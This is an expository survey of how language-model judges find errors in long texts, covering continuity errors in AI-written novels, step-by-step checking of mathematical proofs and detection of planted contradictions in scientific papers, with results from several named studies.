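Running summaries tend to drop or change details that a judge needs in order to find errors. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, give examples from AI systems that write novels chapter by chapter. One of their systems, RollSum, sees only an outline and a summary of the earlier chapters, and it rewrites the summary after each chapter. It wrote a 100,000-word story about a videotape that implants false memories in people born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. In chapter 13, a Dr. Vale gives her year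 of birth as 1961. By chapter 36, the summary lists it as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963.

A judge reading chapter 38 with that summary would see two matching dates. The summary had grown to more than 4,000 words by then, four times the limit for Yang and Jin's plot summaries, so making it longer would not necessarily have preserved the date.

Wan and Chen's own system, NSTAgent, keeps separate entries for characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and changes only the entries that need it. This prevented many such drifts, but in one story the system renamed Bishop Armitage as Bishop Haldane in chapter 4, then recorded the new name and used it after that. A judge keeping a similar record would have to compare each new entry with the old one before replacing it, or it could erase the evidence of the error.

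Keeping some of the original wording in the summary also helps. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that repeated merging can amplify invented details. Adding passages from the source at each merge made the final summaries more faithful. A judge could likewise carry forward quotations of names, dates and quantities. Checking the summary afterwards is less reliable, at least with smaller models. In *LongNovel* (2026), open models with up to 32 billion parameters were poor at detecting false statements in summaries of novels.

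### Finding continuity errors

Reader ratings can't show which protocol finds the most flaws, because people may love a book with a plot hole and dislike a consistent one. Ratings also depend on who chooses to read a book. For example, readers of the latest volume in a series probably liked the earlier ones.

A model's quality score can be just as uninformative about consistency. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge the quality of 100,000-word stories that RollSum produced with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and also look for contradictions in them. The judge gave the stories an average of 9.0 out of 10 for writing quality but reported about 12 contradictions per 10,000 words in their closing chapters.

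*From Personas to Plot* (2026) averages two models' scores for the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences. A contradiction between two chapters can lower the average only if a model detects it when scoring the whole story, and even then it affects only part of the average.

A more direct test is to ask the judge for continuity errors, which *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) defines as events or details that conflict with what a story has already established. In that study, the judge sees the whole story and is asked to quote both the line with the error and the earlier line it contradicts. But many tests use very short stories, such as those in the plot-hole benchmark *Finding Flawed Fictions*, which average 731 words.

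Li and colleagues used stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and sorted continuity errors into 19 types. On average, 31% of the story's length separated a geographical contradiction from the fact it contradicted, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The average distance for confusions of narrative perspective was 5%. A judge reading isolated chapters could therefore catch many perspective errors but would miss most geographical contradictions.

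To test their checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker, based on o4-mini, looks for one of five categories of error at a time. It found 55% of the planted errors, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional web novelists found only 17%, but they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so more careful readers would probably have found more.

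Wan and Chen extended this test to 100,000 words. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched complete stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in those of 20,000 words and 9.3 in those of 100,000, only about 2.5 times as many in stories five times as long. Judges of long translations show the same pattern.

Wan and Chen's remedy resembles focused prompting, but with a much larger piece. They give the judge the whole story, with a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words, and it reports only contradictions whose later passage comes after the marker. The judge reported 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words this way in NSTAgent's longest stories, compared with 0.9 when it searched complete stories by an earlier version of the system. The method probably accounts for only part of the increase, because the two sets of stories differ and the last chapters have the most earlier material to contradict.

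In another of their comparisons, on 20 short stories, marking every chapter raised the share of confirmed errors that the judge found from about 38% to 91%. This is weaker evidence for focused prompting than it appears, because the judge was told to report only errors that came after a marker, even in the version that had no markers.

The best evidence that a current judge can compare distant passages comes from a test in which Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of conflicting statements, with the statements in a pair up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all of them. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53% in those of 50,000 words or more. Advice based on the judges of 2024 may therefore be out of date where it assumes that a model can't use a whole novel.

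However, the planted statements were easy to notice, and the judge may still miss subtler contradictions. It also wrongly reported contradictions of the type being tested in 6 of the 24 inserted pairs that did not conflict. It typically listed a real contradiction under about four types, which inflates the raw counts.

Wan and Chen did not test a judge that reads chapter by chapter. Such a judge would have extra difficulty with fiction, because a story may include a deliberate contradiction and explain it later. A murder victim who turns up alive in chapter 20 looks like an error until chapter 25 reveals that the body was someone else's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker does not distinguish such twists from mistakes, even though it sees the complete story. A judge reading in order would have to wait until the last chapter before deciding that an unexplained contradiction was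 a mistake.

It would also have to wait before reporting an abandoned plot thread, because a later chapter might resume it. Wan and Chen make an exception for this error and have the judge check the whole story for it, not just the chapters after the marker.

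## Checking mathematical proofs step by step

Each step in a finished proof has to follow from the problem, known results or earlier steps, and the proof is correct only if every step does. A judge should not need later text to explain an apparent mistake, as they might with a novel. They could therefore check a step using only that step and the few statements it relies on, which makes proofs well suited to judging in pieces.

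In a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, every premise is explicit, and a program checks each inference. Ordinary mathematical prose leaves many premises unstated, so a language model judging it has to work out what each step relies on as well as whether the step follows.

### One wrong step is enough

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, built a judge called ParaStepVerifier around this idea. Suppose a solution S to a problem P has steps s₁ to sₙ. Let V(sᵢ) be 1 if step i follows from the problem and the steps before it, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

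Correctness(S) = V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ).

A single zero makes the whole product zero. V(sᵢ) is itself a product, with one factor for each type of error the judge checks for, so the rule assumes that the list of types covers every way a step can fail. It also assumes that the solution needs every step, because a mistake in an abandoned attempt makes the product zero just as one in the main argument does. Finally, it assumes that if all the steps are valid, together they solve the problem.

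In practice, V(sᵢ) is the judge's opinion, so a single false alarm is enough to fail a sound proof.

ParaStepVerifier sends one prompt per step, all in parallel. Each prompt also contains the later steps, to show where the solution is heading, but the judge must assess the step only on what comes before it. This is focused prompting rather than incremental reveal. The judge doesn't know whether the earlier steps passed their checks, but this doesn't affect the product of the step verdicts, which is already zero if any earlier step failed.

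Guo and colleagues tested it on AI solutions to 204 competition problems. Mathematics graduate students had checked the solutions. For the 146 problems with a final answer, the models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. One solution found the correct value for the largest possible root of a polynomial by assuming, without justification, that its other four roots were equal.

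The table shows four judges' F1 scores, in percent, for identifying flawed solutions. The judge uses the checklist to look for guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies.

| Judge | Whole solution | Step by step | Whole solution, checklist | Step by step, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
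| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

For three of the four judges, the checklist helped more than splitting the solution. Once the judge had the checklist, splitting added between 0.6 and 7.6 points. The annotators had sorted the flawed solutions into categories much like those in the checklist, so the judge could also use it to see what the annotators counted as a flaw.

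Guo and colleagues report larger gains on solutions with more than nine steps, where QwQ-32B's score rose from 66.7% to 85.7%. But three quarters of the solutions have seven steps or fewer, so this result is probably based on only a few cases.

F1 scores also run high here because most of the solutions are flawed. A judge that rejected all 146 solutions with a final answer would be right about 60% of them and miss no flawed ones, for an F1 of about 75%. The scores in the table also cover 58 proof problems, so they aren't directly comparable with this figure. Still, a judge can clearly raise its F1 by becoming harsher, and requiring every step to pass makes it harsher.

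### Missed errors and false rejections

A judge can accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one, and a single score can hide which mistake it tends to make. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this tendency strictness in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. They count the sound solutions the judge accepts and, separately, the flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step. Noticing an error but placing it at the wrong step counts as a failure.

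The judges read the complete solution in one prompt, then write a paragraph about each step. This is whole-context presentation with a step-by-step assessment, though mathematics researchers often call it step-level verification.

The table gives results on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of AI solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition. FARE-20B is a model fine-tuned for evaluation. "Steered" means the researchers altered the model's internal activations.

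| Judge | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be more critical | 18.0% | 78.6% |
| Same, majority of eight readings | 18.8% | 92.1% |
| Same, one reading, steered | 21.5% | 76.2% |
| FARE-20B | 28.5% | 76.2% |
| FARE-20B, majority of eight readings | 28.3% | 87.3% |
| FARE-20B, steered | 37.3% | 81.0% |

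Telling Qwen3-8B to be more critical helped it find the first error in 5 more of every 100 flawed solutions, but also made it reject 15 more of every 100 sound ones. A majority vote over eight readings undid most of those false rejections and found almost no additional errors, because voting can cancel mistakes that vary from one reading to the next but can't help with an error that the judge misses nearly every time.

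Zhou and colleagues also found that the judge's activations indicate its verdict on a step before it has written anything about that step. They collected runs in which the same model either caught or accepted the same faulty step. In each run, they recorded the activations at the paragraph break just before the judge discussed it. Subtracting the averages gives a direction in the model's activations,

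d = (average before correct rejections) − (average before false acceptances).

Adding a multiple of d at the paragraph breaks makes the judge stricter. In one case, a solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the ordinary judge repeated the mistake and accepted it. The steered judge redid the arithmetic and got x + 59.

With Qwen3-8B on one set of problems, this reduced missed errors by up to a third. A second direction, calculated from sound solutions, reduced false rejections by up to 56.5%. But using either direction in every case made the other kind of mistake more common. The steered judges in the table therefore use a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the whole solution is likely to be correct, then chooses which way to steer. So even this form of step checking benefits from assessing the solution as a whole.

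### What whole-proof grading achieves

Strictness may also explain why another test of step-by-step judging came out differently. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model split each proof into steps, then highlighted one step per prompt for a judge to check. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. The proofs accepted this way were more likely to be correct than those accepted by a whole-proof judge, but the step-by-step judge rejected many more sound proofs and was less accurate overall. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that whole-proof grading worked best.

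The two studies are compatible if splitting mainly makes judges stricter. Stricter judges get a higher F1 in Guo and colleagues' study, because F1 there measures how well a judge identifies flawed solutions in a set where most are flawed. Accuracy also counts each rejection of a sound proof as an error.

The results of whole-proof grading depend heavily on the prompt. On 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, Qwen3-30B accepted nearly all the correct proofs with one prompt, but only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Each verdict was a majority vote over five readings.

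Training on human-graded proofs brought the lenient prompt close to the strict one, at 95% and 54%. But on separate problems with known final answers, the solutions the trained judge accepted were hardly more likely to have the right answer than those it accepted before training. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mostly taught the model to recognise badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

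A judge can score well on some benchmarks without understanding the proofs. In one set, many of the geometry proofs were incorrect, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs tended to separate sections with three hyphens. A rule that rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted the other proofs only if they contained the three hyphens, was right 65% of the time, better than GPT-4.1.

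Even a strong judge can accept bad proofs when nearly all the candidates are bad. GPT-5 judged 48 flawed proofs of two very hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and accepted 7 of them. Giving it a correct solution for comparison or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. Newer models may do better, but a developer who generates hundreds of proofs and keeps any that pass could still end up with mostly false ones.

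### Rewriting a proof as blocks

The steps of a written proof are often hard to judge on their own, because a step may rely on a definition two pages earlier or use a word in a slightly different sense. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof before judging it. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary language, but it is divided into blocks that each state their premises, a conclusion and the argument connecting them.

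The method has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a theorem supported by propositions and lemmas. It must not repair anything, so a false statement in the original has to stay false.
2. A faithfulness check compares the blocks with the original. If a block claims more, claims less or leaves out part of the argument, the model tries the rewrite again.
3. The judge checks each block in a separate prompt, which includes the statements that the block relies on but not their proofs. The judge assumes that earlier results are correct, but has to confirm that the block applies them properly.
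4. A final pass compares every alarm with the original proof. It discards errors that the rewriting introduced and can add errors that the block checks missed.

An AI solution to a 2024 IMO problem shows how the block check can help. An early result established that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Someone reading the whole solution might remember the early result only roughly and miss the error. The block check puts the exact statement next to the argument that misuses it, and the judge caught the error.

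Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the context needed to check a block does not have to grow with the length of the proof, provided a suitable rewrite of the proof exists. If blocks have at most L characters and inherit premises through at most D levels, each check needs a context of at most a constant times L(L + D + 1). The rewriting and the final pass still need the whole original proof, so the method combines checks of isolated blocks with whole-context presentation.

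### How block checking compares

The most demanding test used 16 AI-generated proofs of research-level problems. Mathematicians acting as referees had identified 24 errors in 13 of them. The judge had to explain what was wrong as well as where. With one run of GPT-5.5, block checking found 66% of the errors and whole-proof grading found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Precision was similar, at 77% for block checking and 76% for whole-proof grading. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which of the judge's complaints matched an error on the list.

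On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps when GPT-5.4 mini pooled the complaints from eight runs, but block checking wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution. In a third test, on research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, block checking again found more errors and made fewer complaints that didn't match a known error, though both methods missed about 40% of the errors.

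Comparing equal numbers of runs favours block checking, because each of its runs uses many more calls. A solution in Hard2Verify becomes about ten blocks, so one run takes at least 22 calls: one to rewrite the solution, ten to check the rewrite, ten to check the mathematics and one for the final pass. Whole-proof grading takes one call. On the research-level proofs, however, repeating the whole-proof judge barely increased the number of errors it found, so more repeats probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

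Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on Hard2Verify, which gives a better idea of why it works:

- Without the final pass, block checking did worse than ordinary whole-proof grading. Many of its alarms evidently came from the rewriting or from minor objections.
- Without the separate block checks, a judge that received the original and the rewrite in one prompt still beat the ordinary whole-proof judge, so the rewrite was useful in itself.
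- Without the faithfulness check, results were only slightly worse.
- Without the rewrite, a judge that saw the whole solution but assessed one original step per call was more cautious. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to find as many wrong steps as the whole-proof judge found in one call.
- A judge that saw only the problem and a single step had lower precision and lower recall than the one that saw the whole solution.

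The result for focused prompting without the rewrite is surprising, because the same approach made the judge too strict in Mahdavi and colleagues' test. Differences in scoring may partly explain this. Hard2Verify marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, but a judge asked about that step alone may reasonably find nothing wrong with it. Mahdavi and colleagues scored the verdict on the whole proof, which one rejected step is enough to fail. The models and prompts also differed. Either way, the gains from block checking depended on clearly stated premises and a chance for the judge to recheck the errors it flagged, not only on asking more questions.

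### Condensing a long chain of reasoning

A reasoning model's output is often much messier than a proof, with abandoned approaches, repeated calculations and corrections, sometimes over many thousands of tokens. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) condense this output before judging it. A model reduces it to the steps that lead to the answer, usually about seven, and leaves out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. The judge, the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), then reads all the steps and returns the number of the first wrong one, or −1 if there is none.

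Step-by-step proof checking aims to find the first error because later steps may depend on it. A valid calculation that starts from a false equation doesn't prove its conclusion, and whether to label the calculation itself right or wrong is mostly a matter of convention.

OPV reports the first error, but its instructions require it to evaluate the entire solution. Suppose a student solving √(x + 2) = x squares both sides to get x + 2 = x² and writes, "The solutions are 2 and −1." In the next step, the student tests both numbers and discards −1, because √1 is not −1. A judge reading a growing prefix could stop at the false statement. Under OPV's instructions, the statement is acceptable because the student corrects it.

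A solution that tries several approaches also passes under the instructions if its conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound. Neither exception fits the product rule, under which one false step always makes the whole proof fail. The rule applies to the argument that remains after corrections, and a judge can't identify that argument until it has read the whole solution.

To train OPV, Wu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 expert annotations. They focused mainly on solutions where repeated runs of the current judge disagreed about the first error. In training, the judge lost a point for calling a flawed solution sound or a sound solution flawed. When it correctly called a solution flawed, it scored higher the closer the step it identified was to the first wrong step.

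On a test set of about 2,200 solutions, without reference answers, OPV correctly distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones 83.1% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the untrained model and 75.2% for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. When the judge also had to identify the exact first error in flawed solutions, the scores fell to 71.9%, 61.7% and 61.0%, respectively. All these results use majority votes over eight readings. On ProcessBench, an older benchmark with simpler mistakes, OPV detected flawed solutions with roughly 96% accuracy, about the same as the best larger models.

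All the judges read condensed solutions in the main test, so these results show the value of the training but not whether condensing helped. Running the same judge on the same reasoning, with and without condensing, would settle this.

Condensing a solution can also create or hide errors. Wu and colleagues ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set, and it flagged 53,700. To save money, they used the summaries the original model had written instead of making new ones. Experts examined 50 flagged solutions and confirmed errors in 44. Two of the six false alarms came from summaries that had left gaps in sound reasoning.

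The experts looked only at flagged solutions, so this check couldn't reveal the opposite problem, a summary that repairs a flawed argument. The condensing prompt somewhat encourages such repairs because it requires a solution with no logical gaps, though it also forbids adding anything that isn't in the original.

Even experts don't always agree on where the first error is. For 15% of the flawed competition solutions in the test set, only two of the three experts agreed on its location to within two steps. Experts reviewing agent logs disagreed far more often, but Wu and colleagues had excluded solutions on which their experts didn't agree enough.

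### A proof with a missing case

A judge can check every step correctly and still accept a false theorem. Take the claim that n² + n + 1 is never a multiple of 3, for any whole number n, and the following proof:

1. If n = 3k for some whole number k, then n² + n + 1 = 3(3k² + k) + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
2. If n = 3k + 2, then n² + n + 1 = 3(3k² + 5k + 2) + 1, which also leaves a remainder of 1.
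3. In both cases, n² + n + 1 is not a multiple of 3.

All three steps are valid, so the product rule gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. But the proof omits the case n = 3k + 1, and the claim is false because the expression equals 3 when n = 1.

A judge that sees each step in isolation has no error to flag. A judge that sees a growing prefix can't mark the proof incomplete after step 1 or 2, because the missing case might come next. By step 3 it has the whole proof, but if it is asked only whether step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, the right answer is yes. Focused prompting has the same weakness. If the proof had included a fourth step, "So the claim holds for every n", a judge could have rejected that step. Whether step checking catches the gap can therefore depend on whether the proof states the unjustified conclusion.

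The simplest remedy is to add a factor to the product:

Correctness(S) = C × V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ),

where C is 1 if the steps together prove the statement in the problem, and 0 otherwise. A judge needs the original problem and the overall structure of the proof to decide C, but not necessarily every calculation.

Rewriting the proof as blocks can supply this check. The top block has to state the theorem and explain how the propositions imply it, so its judge would see a claim about every whole number next to two results that cover only n = 3k and n = 3k + 2. The missing case, n = 3k + 1, is a structural flaw in the original proof, but the judge could find it by reading the top block alone.

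That works only if the top block states the original claim. If the rewritten theorem covers just the two cases that the proof handles, every block is correct but they prove a different statement. For the research-level problems, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate check that compares what the proof establishes with the problem as set. The judge has to reject a proof that adds an assumption, reaches a weaker conclusion or leaves out a case. They gave the whole-proof judge an equivalent check, so the comparison between the two methods doesn't show how much the check helped.

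Circular arguments cause trouble for a different reason. Suppose the proofs of lemmas A and B each use the other lemma. A judge that may assume B while checking A, and A while checking B, will find both proofs valid. ParaStepVerifier's rule excludes this in principle, because each step may rely only on earlier ones and whichever lemma comes first relies on the other, which has not yet been proved. Barkallah and colleagues likewise require an order in which no block relies on a later one. A circular proof can't be put in such an order without changing the argument, so if the rewriting model produces an ordered version anyway, the faithfulness check has to detect the change.

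## Finding contradictions in scientific papers

The abstract and conclusion of a research paper must agree with proofs, tables and experiments many pages away. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives each judge one part of the paper to check but also shows it the rest, much as focused prompting does with the sentences of a translation.

### How the Paper Assistant Tool works

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a segmenter first groups a paper's pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments. It gives each segment a compute budget based on its density and difficulty. Segments can overlap and combine pages from different parts of the paper, so a theorem and its proof in an appendix could go to the same reviewer. Each reviewer checks one segment with the full paper as context.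 A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues considered two simpler designs. A single call with the whole paper can run out of tokens for reasoning, because a hard proof takes many to check. Repeating that call finds more errors but also produces more false complaints. In their example, a model lists ten problems per reading and each list has a 10% chance of including a critical error, so someone would have to check about 100 complaints to find one. Independent readings may also all concentrate on the same sections.

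Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on part of SPOT, the dataset of flawed published papers on which Son and colleagues had tested o3. SPOT has 91 errors in 83 papers, and many of the errors are visual, such as duplicated figures. The PAT test used only the proof and equation errors in mathematics and computer science, which left 29 errors in 26 papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with the whole paper found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%). PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). A model graded the reports, and one of the researchers checked every grade.

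The best model in the original SPOT study found 21.1% of these errors. Part of the rise since then comes from looser grading, because the new grader accepts any logically equivalent description of the error, while the original required exact keywords.

### What could explain the ten extra errors

PAT used more compute than the single call, and there was no control with equal compute. If each error had a 55% chance of being found in any one reading, independently of other readings, three readings would find 91% of the errors (1 − 0.45³), slightly more than PAT found. But a model finds some real errors nearly every time and others almost never, so rereading helps less than this formula predicts. For o3's four readings of SPOT, the formula gives a recall of 55%, but the actual recall was 38%, and Barkallah and colleagues gained very little from rereading whole proofs. Repetition could therefore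 explain anything from a small part of PAT's lead to most of it.

A smaller concern is that a search could turn up a correction or retraction notice, since the errors in SPOT are publicly documented. PAT searches only at the end, to check for invented references and results, which makes this less likely. The model may also have seen the notices in training, but that would help the single call too.

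The merging stage should mainly affect precision, which the SPOT test did not measure. The only evidence on false complaints comes from two trials in which authors could run PAT on their papers before submitting them to a conference. Among survey respondents, 56% at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and 65% at ICML, a machine learning conference, said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Over 90% at both still found it mostly or very helpful. These trials used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

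Two more tests would show where the gain comes from. One would use as much compute as PAT to read the whole paper repeatedly, then merge the results in the same way. The other would check whether the segment reviewers use the rest of the paper, by hiding it from them and seeing if they still find as many errors.

Many of these errors may have been detectable without comparing distant passages. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, for example, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Finding that error required only closer scrutiny of one claim. The SPOT result therefore shows that PAT is good at finding mathematical errors, but provides little evidence of how well it finds contradictions between sections.

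### Changing a claim and leaving the evidence

A more direct test is to change one statement in a paper and leave the evidence against it elsewhere. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors of this and related kinds in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In one example, the introduction gives a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still give 2.25. A model proposed the edits, and Alharbi checked that a reader could detect each error from the rest of the paper.

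Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed each complete paper. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract with the results and tables, and the text with the figures. Both models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the added instruction gave the models no new evidence, so they had been missing errors that they could already detect.

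Alharbi also reports results by type of error. Statistical errors, such as a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", were visible in a single sentence. Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found 67% of these but only 36% of the numbers that conflicted with another section. Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

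This fits the idea that distant comparisons are harder, but distance isn't the only difference. Calling a p-value of 0.08 significant is a well-known mistake, and models' training data probably includes many criticisms of it. A better comparison would place the same conflicting number one paragraph from the number it contradicts in some copies of a paper and ten pages from it in others.

The odds of finding an error were about 1.5 times higher when the models received only the text than when they also received the figures. Pixtral-Large detected 36% of conflicting numbers from the text alone, but only 20% with the figures. The evidence for these errors was already in the text or tables, so the images mostly gave the model more to process.

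### Which planted errors need a distant comparison

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a wider range of designs. They planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all of 20 pages or fewer. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones. Each altered copy contained four errors, one of each type: citation, numerical, mathematical and general. Across the three altered copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one.

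The error types mix local and structural flaws. Among the number errors, one sentence describes a 200-fold speed-up as a reduction from 13 hours to 6 minutes, which a judge can check without the rest of the paper. In another paper, the abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies but the body mentions 14. General issues range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the main finding. Most citation errors require comparing the text with the cited paper or with what the model already knows about that paper.

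Zubeldia and colleagues don't give detection rates for these narrower kinds of error, but their results by severity give some indication. The subtle general issues are typos, small changes in notation and broken references. The clear ones include methods that don't match the results and evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. Excluding the two weakest, reviewers detected an average of 54% of the subtle issues and 41% of the clear ones in astrophysics, and 71% and 45% in machine learning. They explain that the typos were easier to spot.

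The blatant general issues, which include contradictions between abstract and body, had the highest rates, at 69% and 81%. So an error that requires comparing distant passages can still be easy to find if the conflict is large and involves a main claim.

Larger number errors were also easier to find. When GPT-5.5 received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found all the blatant number errors in both fields, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Some of the subtle errors may be undetectable. One changes the number of galaxies in a table row from 47,279 to 47,269, but the abstract gives only a rounded total of about 290,000 for the whole sample. A reviewer could catch this only if something else in the paper depended on the exact count.

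### Instructions, tools and separate checks

Zubeldia and colleagues compared twelve reviewers, including three models, each used in a single call, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs and fetch papers. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which has a separate module for each of the four types of error. The three models and Claude Code received either the one-sentence request or nearly 6,000 words of instructions adapted from Skepthical. In a further test, they received a 471-word prompt that names the four types and gives a brief example of each.

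The table shows the percentage of planted errors that some of these reviewers found, first in astrophysics papers and then in machine learning papers. The last column gives the share of complaints about the clean copies that were clearly false.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one call | One sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 | 9 / 9 |
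| GPT-5.5, one call | 471 words | 29 / 42 | 89 / 96 | 91 / 91 | 69 / 76 | 69 / 76 | 17 / 21 |
| GPT-5.5, one call | Long | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3 / 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call | One sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 | 1 / 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call | Long | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5 / 12 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | One sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 | 7 / 7 |
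| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Long | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 4 / 7 |
| Skepthical | Separate modules | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 3 / 4 |

A model given the whole paper in a single call can evidently find most of the planted numerical errors, many of which can be found only by comparing passages. But performance depends heavily on the instructions. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors than a single call to the same model, because it only read the paper and replied. With the long prompt, it ran its own checks in Python and more than doubled its overall detection rate in both fields.

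Much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what to look for. With the 471-word prompt, one call to GPT-5.5 came within two points of Skepthical's overall rate in both fields, but it made far more false complaints, mostly about mathematics in the astrophysics papers. A Skepthical review costs about $2.41 and one call with the long prompt averages $0.55, so the extra money appears to improve precision more than recall. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, and Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test an equally expensive group of single calls.

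Skepthical's number checks show the strength and weakness of working claim by claim. Two models independently list numerical statements, and the system keeps the ones they agree on. A third model rereads each quoted passage to confirm the number, and a program checks the arithmetic. Another model then reads the complete paper to look for quantities whose values differ between distant parts of the text.

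In the astrophysics papers, this module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found. It missed the other nine because it never selected the relevant statements for checking, and other parts of the review caught them. The mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors Skepthical found, and models reading the whole paper caught most of the others. Claude made these attributions in a single pass, so the counts are approximate. Still, they suggest that an evaluator who relies on separate checks should also read the whole text.

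There was little sign that a serious error drew attention away from the others. Reviewers found 50% of errors when the worst other error in the same copy was clear and 45% when it was blatant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every altered copy had four errors, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers would be more likely to find an error if it were the only one.

Real papers also contain errors that nobody planted. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, with a second call to remove false complaints. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of its complaints and confirmed 263 (83%). Because published papers contain so many genuine errors, Zubeldia and colleagues had to assess the complaints about clean copies individually.

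Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, including 67% of the mathematical errors and 54% of the wrong references to equations, tables or figures. A judge has to look at what a reference points to in order to know that it is wrong. But each category had so few errors that this gap is only weak evidence that errors are harder to find when the judge has to check another part of the paper.

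### Errors noticed but left out of the review

All these tests score the final review, so an error the judge noticed but didn't mention counts as a miss. ProReviewer, a system that reads papers section by section, keeps a record that shows some of these unmentioned errors. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use it.

At each step, the model sees the table of contents, the section it has just opened and its log of claims from the paper, open questions and notes. This is a form of incremental reveal with a running summary, except that the model chooses what to read next and can return to the original text of earlier sections.

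In one review, the paper's abstract claimed that a system could reconstruct a 3D scene in under 10 seconds. The model logged the claim as unverified and noted that the abstract gave neither the hardware nor the number of images. It later searched the paper for the running time and hardware, but found only the hardware used for training. It then marked the claim invalid and listed the omission as the first weakness in its review. A judge that saw only the abstract couldn't have determined whether the paper gave these details later.

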